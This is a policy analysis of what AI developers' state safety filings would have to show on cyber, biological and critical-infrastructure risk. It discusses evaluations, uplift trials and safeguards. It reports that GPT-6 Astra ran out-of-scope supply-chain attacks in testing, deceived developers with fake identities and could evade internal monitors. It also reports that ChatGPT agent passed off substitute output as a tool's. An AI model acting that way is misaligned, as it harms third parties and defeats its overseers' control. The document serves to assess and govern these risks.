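AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. But the test can barely measure further improvement, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a tight limit on computing. If a developer's previous model had already mastered a test, a report of no improvement on it would not show a reviewer whether the new model is more capable.

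A model may also have seen the answers during training. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of building exploits, the company worried about this and made a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A filing should therefore give the date the tasks became public and the date the model's training data ends.

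AISI researcher Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that isolated challenges lack the size and complexity of a real network and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. Simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*, are meant to provide some of what these challenges lack.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. By December, two OpenAI models had also solved a harder range, Zero Energy.

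| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so chance could explain some of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The score for GPT-5.5 also changed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 in 10. However, the newer Mythos Preview also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, that the older one could not, although the two versions had the same name.

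A modest success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can easily try again. An attacker who succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. On a real network the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a failed one might alert the defenders. The Last Ones didn't test this, because it had no active defenders or defensive software and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The model also began with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

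Zero Energy partly answers that question. AISI spent five months building it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It has stronger protections, and nobody planted a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems without being given a login. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the run counts but wrongly describes the network as weakly defended, which is true of The Last Ones instead.

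Help Net Security lists several limits to the result. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running on the network's computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts, and one important Windows protection was off. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the test is better evidence of what an attacker can do after gaining a foothold than of whether an attacker can gain one.

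Peter Haigh of the NCSC therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. That seems fair, because many real companies have weaker protections than Zero Energy did. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on November 10–13 and OpenAI released it in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, but the results came out on December 1. A state without its own access to the results would therefore have learned of them only after the model's release.

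The strongest evidence of capability comes from finding unknown flaws in software people use. Nobody has planted an answer for the model to find, so a success can't be an artefact of the test's design. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits, according to OpenAI. Failures are harder to interpret, because the testers don't know whether there was a flaw the model could have found. A developer that relies on such failures should show that skilled people with similar time and tools also failed, or that the model finds flaws of comparable difficulty elsewhere.

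### Attacks nobody requested

All of these tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack, so an analysis also needs to cover attacks that a model starts without being told to. Such attacks fit the state definition of catastrophic risk particularly well because no human supervises them.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would stay within its permitted targets during a security test in a simulation. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software that other people would then install, on targets outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra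 ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The test conditions matter for interpreting these results. AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate filters that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

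The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would do this for ordinary customers. The comparison with the older models is more useful, because it suggests that a more capable model was also more willing or more able to complete an unrequested attack. The test can't separate those two explanations. The difference matters to a reviewer because better training might fix willingness, while greater ability also calls for stronger containment.

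OpenAI's own tests gave very different results. The company ran simulations based on its agents' breach of Hugging Face, giving models the chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, though Astra's system card included them.

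Both results can be correct because OpenAI and AISI tested different situations. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated on making Astra respect security restrictions, and it then tested for a failure resembling that breach. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A filing should include at least one test by people who did not know what the developer had trained the model to avoid.

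The analysis should also show that monitoring would catch an agent that ignores its limits. OpenAI checks Astra's actions and written reasoning, and can stop a task automatically. But according to the system card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to try. The safety argument therefore can't treat monitoring as an independent guarantee, although these findings don't mean that Astra evades the monitors in ordinary use.

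### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI offers the clearest public example of a developer turning such evidence into a decision. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has *High* cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It has *Critical* capability if it meets either of two conditions:

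1. It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity, and build working exploits for them, in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
2. It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The High level is mainly about scale, which criminal groups lack. The Critical level is closer to what only well-resourced states could do before. A developer could use these levels as the tiers in a state filing, but would still have to analyse novices separately, because neither definition measures how much a person's own performance improves.

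OpenAI released its first model treated as High in February 2026 and designated Astra its first Critical model about seven months later, on September 1. A state that reviewed a company's cyber analysis only once a year could have missed the whole change.

Outside evidence supports an increase in capability more clearly than it supports OpenAI's Critical rating. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top tier. These results don't contradict the Critical rating, which requires success against "many" well-protected systems, not all of them. The rating depends heavily on which systems a developer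 counts as well protected, so a filing should list them.

OpenAI decided that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for a release. In its tests of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In practice the attempts would resemble each other, and classifiers and account checks provide further protection, but a reviewer should still ask how well the whole system withstands a persistent attacker. The system card includes a test of this kind, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

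OpenAI gave most customers a version with tight limits on cyber work and gave a small group of testers access to the advanced capabilities. It said that access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. The company's published scores for building exploits reflect the Daybreak Blue configuration, not the version ordinary customers use. A filing should report scores for both configurations.

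### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Developers often argue that a model that can find flaws for criminals can also find them for defenders. Defenders have some advantages over criminals, because they can see their own code and fix the flaws they find.

Good evidence supports the first half of the argument. Two UK government pilots used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI reported that, in a separate project, a model found a weakness in a cloud computing set-up for less than £150. An ordinary user could have combined five steps to reach other people's data, and routine review would probably have missed that path.

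These successes came under unusually good conditions, though. *When AI leaves the lab* explains that the UK government publishes much of its code, so its teams could share it with AI companies with little extra review. A hospital running old proprietary software may have neither the source code nor anyone to fix it.

Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone installs the fix. The NCSC found in its latest annual review that even state-linked intrusions often used flaws that already had a fix, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. It also judged that well-resourced organisations would gain most from using AI in defence, while those with old technology and little money would fall behind and attract more attacks. Finding more flaws also does little to stop attackers who log in with stolen passwords. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity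 problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

Defenders can become much faster and still be exposed to attack for longer. Suppose a software company publishes a fix, which attackers can study to work out the flaw. Attackers need 20 days to build an exploit and customers take 25 days to install the fix, so customers are exposed for 5 days. If AI then cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the customers' time to 10, customers install fixes two and a half times as fast but are exposed for 9 days.

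A developer that claims its model helps defenders as much as attackers should therefore provide these figures, or say that it doesn't have them:

- how long software makers take to issue a fix after the model finds a flaw;
- how long customers take to install it, including the slowest tenth;
- how quickly an attacker with the model could turn a published fix into an exploit;
- how many of the flaws the model reports are real, since false reports waste the time of the people who do the repairs;
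- which defenders have access, and what share of the exposed systems they run.

Speed is also a problem once an attacker is inside. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk. Roth observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the NCSC says that frontier AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers. The available evidence doesn't show whether it has. The evidence that AI helps defenders find flaws is much stronger than the evidence that they can fix those flaws before attackers use them.

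### What restricted access can buy

Companies propose to address this problem by giving only defenders access to the model at first, so that they can fix the vulnerabilities it finds before criminals get anything comparable. Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview, launching a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

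The head start is limited because other developers catch up. AISI's work suggests that models with freely downloadable weights trail the leading ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects such models to reach cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. An early-access programme should therefore set a target for how many of the most serious flaws the software's users will have fixed within about four months. Some organisations take longer than that to replace a vulnerable system, and money or staff would help them more than early access to a model.

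A rival can shorten the head start further by releasing a comparable model. According to Epoch AI, sceptics of Anthropic's claims have pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Restricting access to one model does little to stop an attacker who can easily get a comparable one. The developer should compare its model with those available on the planned release date and update the comparison if the date moves.

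Restrictions can also fail or hurt the wrong people. Amazon found ARTEX users stealing the digital keys that customers use to access AI models and using them to pay for further thefts, according to The Vanguard USA. Vetting customers is therefore not enough unless the developer can also detect when someone else is using their accounts. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that restrictions on leading American models hindered Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the July attack on its systems, so it used a Chinese model with unrestricted weights instead. A defender can't wait several days for approval during an attack. A developer that relies on restricted access should tell the state how it chooses defenders, how quickly it can admit one in an emergency, and how many flaws those defenders have fixed so far.

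## What would the biosecurity analysis have to show?

The biosecurity analysis has to show whether an AI model removes an obstacle that now stops people from making a biological weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards offset the added risk. Testers can't measure this as directly as they can for a cyberattack, because they can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen and see whether a chatbot helps. They have to use harmless substitute tasks and judge how well success on those tasks predicts success at making a dangerous pathogen.

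Past attacks offer little guidance because there have been so few. Suppose the chance of a deliberate outbreak that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 each year. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but there is a 99 per cent chance that ten years will pass without such an outbreak. A developer that reports no known biological misuse of its earlier models has therefore shown very little about the worst case.

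Information alone is also not enough to make a weapon. Someone can follow a correct protocol and still fail, because laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by practising and rarely write down, such as what healthy cells look like. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives.

### Who would the model help?

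Novices are the furthest from being able to make a biological weapon, because they lack the knowledge, the hands-on skill and often the judgement to notice when a model is wrong. But there are so many of them that an analysis can't ignore even a small increase in their chances of success.

Trained groups, such as a state weapons programme or an organisation that employs biologists, already know how to work in a laboratory. They may lack time or a rare specialist's knowledge, and a model can more easily help with those than with manual skill. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that seven outside experts tested a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. They thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, likewise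 suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. A developer that tests only novices may therefore miss the people its model helps most.

*Biological design tools* are AI systems trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict how a sequence will behave or to propose new ones. They would probably fall outside all three state laws, which cover only general-purpose models above the computing threshold. But a frontier model might operate such a tool for someone who couldn't use it alone, or do some of the same work itself.

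The evidence on this has changed quickly. In July 2025, testers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a design tool. It couldn't install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute programs and passed off their output as the tool's. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that, in a harmless design exercise, the model scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people at predicting how unfamiliar sequences would behave. Anthropic calls this kind of ability necessary but insufficient for designing something dangerous. A filing should test the frontier model with the best design tools its users could obtain, because testing the model alone could miss what the two can do together.

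Automation could also weaken the protection that comes from the need for laboratory skill. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have had an AI model design and refine experiments that a robotic laboratory carried out, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. If such laboratories accept work from outsiders, their checks on customers become an important barrier. A developer whose analysis relies on novices' lack of laboratory skill should say whether its argument would still hold if robots did the laboratory work.

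### Which tests should a reviewer trust?

Knowledge tests are the weakest evidence. They can show that a model lacks important information, but leading models now score too high for the tests to offer that reassurance. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Scores this high do not show whether a model could help someone with work in a laboratory.

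Troubleshooting tests are somewhat better, because the model has to work out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Their results depend heavily on the questions. ChatGPT agent scored above the average human on one set of virology problems, but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates on another set, about errors in common protocols. A developer could make its model look more or less dangerous than the evidence warrants by reporting only one of these results.

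A filing should also explain its human scores by describing the experts who took the test, the version of the test and the scoring method. OpenAI reports an average human score of 40 per cent on its virology questions from SecureBio, while Anthropic reports an expert average of 22 per cent on a virology test from the same organisation. Different questions or scoring rules could account for the gap.

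In expert *red-teaming*, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what it gives them. They can ask follow-up questions and spot a fatal mistake in a plausible plan, which a written test may miss. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

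The weakness of red-teaming is that nobody carries out the plans, so someone has to judge whether they would work. In Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5, the specialists who guided the model also graded the resulting scenarios, and considered them largely feasible. In a separate trial of five teams, close examination found critical gaps in every plan. A reviewer should give more weight to the second result, because people are poor judges of plans they helped to write. Testers may also have too little time to show what the model makes possible. Each of OpenAI's seven experts had three to five hours with the model, whereas a determined group could spend months.

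Controlled trials with human participants provide the best evidence of uplift. Researchers randomly give some participants access to a model and others only the internet, then compare their performance. The comparison group provides a measured baseline, which other methods don't reliably provide.

AI models have helped novices much more with biology tasks done at a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed an internet-only group, and even experts, on the computer tasks. According to the review, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group.

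### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether LLMs help novices do biology. In June 2025 the researchers' organisation, Active Site, brought together 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

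For eight weeks, the participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks, without instruction. Together the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the final product. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people in each group completed the three core tasks.

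In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference is not statistically significant.

Other results favoured the AI group. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of its members succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Across four of the tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress more than they helped them finish.

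The participants' habits suggest some reasons. Models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing DNA sequences, and novices would have struggled to notice the errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also used the model to estimate the chance that AI helped at all on such a task, which was about 85 per cent.

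### What could a developer conclude from it?

| Claim in a filing | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete the core tasks | Yes. About 95 per cent of the AI group did not complete them |
| The average uplift on a typical task was probably below 2.6 times | Yes, for a reader who accepts a statistical model chosen after the trial |
| The models gave novices no help | No. The interval includes a doubling, and some help is more likely than none |
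| The models made novices substantially more successful | No. The interval also includes no effect and a slight hindrance |
| Trained groups would gain little | No. The trial studied novices |
| A model released in 2026 gives novices little help | No. Nobody in the trial used it |

The third claim is mistaken because the trial had little power to detect a real difference. It is the most tempting mistake because "no significant difference" sounds like "no difference". The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and the researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

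If a state treated "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, the easiest way for a developer to pass would be to run a small trial. The state should instead ask for the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference. A small trial gives a wide interval, so the developer would have to justify releasing the model even if the true difference were as large as that upper figure.

The interval also describes the chance of success for each person who tries, but it can't show how many people would try. Active Site paid its volunteers to attend and supplied the laboratory and materials. If access to a model leads more people to believe they could succeed, attempts may rise even if the success rate doesn't. If obtaining materials is the main obstacle, help with technique may matter less than the trial suggests.

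The choice of comparison group also matters. Active Site blocked the internet group's access to AI models, which fits the statutory baseline because the baseline also excludes help available from other foundation models. But many people now have free access to older models. A new trial could add a third group that uses those models, which would show what the newest model adds beyond them.

For a developer releasing a model now, the trial's biggest problem is the age of the models it tested. Participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and some had GPT-5 for only the last few weeks. Newer models may not make the mistakes that held participants back, and people have since had more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026,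 still cites the trial as evidence about novices in the laboratory.

Companies can't easily run such a trial before each release. One of the trial's senior authors explains for METR that a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He proposes trials about every six months, and quicker tests of each model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and setting up the trial took four people more than a year.

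The proposal works only if a company can tighten its safeguards when a later trial finds more risk than expected. A company that posts its model's weights for download can't do that, so it would need the trial results before release. For other releases, a filing could cite the most recent pooled trial and compare the new model with the models in that trial on the same tests, focusing on the model mistakes that stopped participants from succeeding. If the new model no longer makes those mistakes, the old result is weak evidence that the new model is safe.

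### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Companies turn this evidence into decisions by means of capability thresholds. Two of Anthropic's concern chemical and biological weapons, which it abbreviates as CB.

| Threshold | Who the model helps | What the help would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People or groups with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining, and then using, a known weapon that could cause catastrophe |
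| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Development of a new weapon from start to finish without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need |
| OpenAI High | Novices | Meaningful help in creating severe biological harm |

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. Comparing each release only with the one before could miss this cumulative change. OpenAI then took the same precaution with GPT-5. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises this willingness to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers.

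Anthropic reasons similarly about CB-1. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 meets the definition, but would need compelling evidence to treat the model as not meeting it. So it applies the safeguards that CB-1 requires.

The decision on CB-2 was much closer. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached it came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three with relevant specialist knowledge and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. The work took 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

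Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If all six teams had been equally good, generalist teams would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team used the model, so the graders could only estimate how much time it saved. The exercise does give some reason to doubt that specialists keep a large advantage once everyone has the model.

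Anthropic argues that the model falls short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, so the model could be more or less capable than the assessment suggests.

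Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models had. But it also said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because a model can make an expert team faster and more likely to succeed without replacing its rarest specialist. The second finding is more important here because state law doesn't use Anthropic's thresholds, and "expert-level assistance" to a trained group could qualify as a catastrophic risk even if the model doesn't replace a specialist.

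The wording of the threshold may also have affected the result. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that CB-2 used to concern help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic reportedly calls the new wording a clarification. If ConductAtlas' account is right, Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold as previously worded. When a company has changed a threshold since its last major release, its filing should give the result under both versions.

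Anthropic reached the same overall result for its next two leading models. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capability. In September, it gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating "with some uncertainty" and kept its existing biological safeguards.

Both companies assume that their models have reached the lower threshold. At the higher one, Anthropic accepted an uncertain judgement that Mythos 5 fell short. If developers had to assume that a model has any dangerous capability their tests can't rule out, Mythos 5 would have counted as CB-2. Anthropic could fairly answer that its testers saw specific weaknesses and that it added new safeguards anyway. But it described the remaining risk as "low" without giving a probability, and left a fuller discussion to a later report. A state that wants an analysis before release would have to ask for that discussion to be included.

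### What evidence about safeguards would count?

Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that pass many biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A reviewer needs to know how often such classifiers miss harmful requests and stop harmless ones.

Suppose customers send ten million biology questions, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99 per cent of harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones would miss one harmful question and block about 100,000 harmless ones. A large number of blocked requests is therefore not evidence that a filter is stopping attackers. False alarms also matter because they affect people doing useful work, such as developing vaccines. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions triggers Fable 5's biology filter. Anthropic acknowledges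 that it made the filter broad so that it could launch sooner, and says it will make it more precise.

A reviewer can also misjudge the risk of a whole project from error rates for single questions. Suppose someone needs harmful answers to 20 questions and the filter misses one in ten. If the misses were independent, that person would have almost no chance of getting all 20 without setting off the filter. But someone with one jailbreak that works every time could get all of them. The developer should therefore report in the filing whether any tester found a method that worked across many questions, how long it took to find, and how quickly the developer blocked it.

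Outsiders should do some of this testing. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio tested that model and that OpenAI rewards people who find ways round its biological safeguards. A reward programme in which nobody succeeds is reassuring only if capable people took part, so the developer should report how many did, what access they had and how large the reward was. The developer should also report what the older model can do, because customers whose questions the filter diverts to it still get its answers.

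Customer screening matters because some researchers have good reasons to want the unrestricted model. Anthropic is giving vetted users access to the biological capabilities of Mythos 5. A convincing filing would describe the checks on a person's identity, institution and purpose, give the number of applicants accepted and refused, and explain how the company would notice if someone other than the approved user were using an account.

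None of this protects against theft of the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example through theft, but doesn't believe such states currently prioritize this. The argument for safety against the best-equipped trained groups therefore depends much more on security than on filters.

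A developer may also point to barriers it doesn't control. The main one is *DNA synthesis screening*, in which companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. Screening is a real obstacle, but a model might help someone evade it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for this ability, the model had some success against at least one screening method for 2 of 10 test pathogens.

Anthropic's lower level of concern requires success against at least one screening method for all ten pathogens, and its higher level requires success against every method for at least one pathogen. A model that succeeded against one method for nine pathogens would reach neither level, which could matter if some suppliers screen less thoroughly than others. A developer should count supplier screening as a barrier only as far as it can show what share of suppliers screen and how well their checks hold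 up against its own model. It should also state the residual risk without screening.

### How can a filing leave out dangerous detail?

A biological analysis could help an attacker if it explained which obstacles a model overcomes and how. The developer can leave out those details and still support its conclusions, because a reviewer needs only the reasoning, the numbers and the limits of each test.

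A developer can test a model on harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as more dangerous work, such as protecting a crop or producing a harmless virus. Because the tasks are harmless, the developer can describe them fairly openly. But skill at these tasks may not carry over to the dangerous work, so the developer should explain why it chose each task and which parts of the real threat the task leaves untested.

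The main document could safely contain:

- the type of actor and the broad stage of work in each threat model, without naming a pathogen or a method;
- the number and background of participants, the time they had, the comparison group, and the results with their intervals;
- whether testers used the version for release, and any differences if they didn't;
- the number of serious safeguard failures and the time taken to fix them, without the wording that caused them;
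- the names of outside reviewers who saw the full record, and any disagreement they had with the conclusion.

Anthropic's human testers, for example, used an earlier version of Mythos 5 without refusal training. The company expected that version's abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but didn't compare the two directly. Anthropic could disclose this without helping anyone cause harm.

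The main document should leave out test questions, complete transcripts, successful jailbreaks and detailed lists of the model's errors. Even a list of errors could show an attacker which of the model's answers to check. A few qualified reviewers could examine this material under secure conditions and report whether it supports the developer's summary. Someone with biological expertise should also read the whole filing before the developer sends it, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal more together.

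## What would the critical infrastructure analysis have to show?

The critical infrastructure analysis has to show whether releasing an AI model could leave many people without water, power, medical care or another essential service, and for how long. An attacker using the model could cause such a loss, as could a utility using it for its own work, so the analysis has to cover accidents and dependence as well as misuse. Other organisations hold much of the information it needs.

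The three state laws don't use the term "critical infrastructure", so a state would have to supply a definition. The usual one comes from a federal law of 2001. It covers systems and assets so vital to the United States that losing them would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* lists 16 sectors that contain such systems:

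- energy, dams, nuclear facilities, and water and wastewater;
- healthcare, emergency services, and food and agriculture;
- communications, information technology, financial services and transportation;
- chemicals, critical manufacturing and the defence industrial base;
- government facilities and commercial facilities.

The list helps check that an analysis covers every sector, but it is too broad to supply the scenarios. Federal officials had a similar problem when they tried to list individual assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that their database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations separately. Planners later focused more on the functions the country needs to keep going. That approach suits an AI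 developer better, because a developer can't list every pumping station but can consider what would happen if a city's water supply stopped.

### Why start from the consequences?

The Congressional Research Service calls the federal definition "consequence oriented", because a system counts as critical if its loss would do enough damage. A cybersecurity analysis starts from what an attacker can do. The two analyses can reach very different conclusions about the same model. If a criminal uses it to take over a water company's billing system, that is a serious cybersecurity finding, but it doesn't interrupt the water supply. A city may lose its drinking water without any attacker if the company's own AI agent fails to order treatment chemicals.

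Since 2009, federal officials have judged how critical an asset is by four possible consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and effects on national security. A developer could use the same measures, but should add how long the service would be unavailable and what people could use instead. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can get through a six-hour blackout, but may have to move its patients during a four-day one. A utility regulator can examine a claim such as "About 200,000 people could lose power for more than two days," while "The model could disrupt the energy sector" is too vague to be useful.

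From each serious loss, the developer can work backwards to the ways its model might cause it. There are three main routes:

1. **Attack.** Someone uses the model against *industrial control systems*, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators.
2. **Agent error.** An operator gives an AI agent access to those systems, and the agent makes a mistake.
3. **Shared failure.** Many operators depend on one model or provider, which then fails, changes or becomes unavailable.

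### Attacks on industrial equipment

Breaking into a control system is often not enough to cause physical harm. The attacker also has to work out what the equipment does and which settings matter. Changing other settings may have no effect, and even when the attacker changes one that matters, the system may correct it. In the past, attackers needed a lot of preparation and specialist knowledge of the particular plant.

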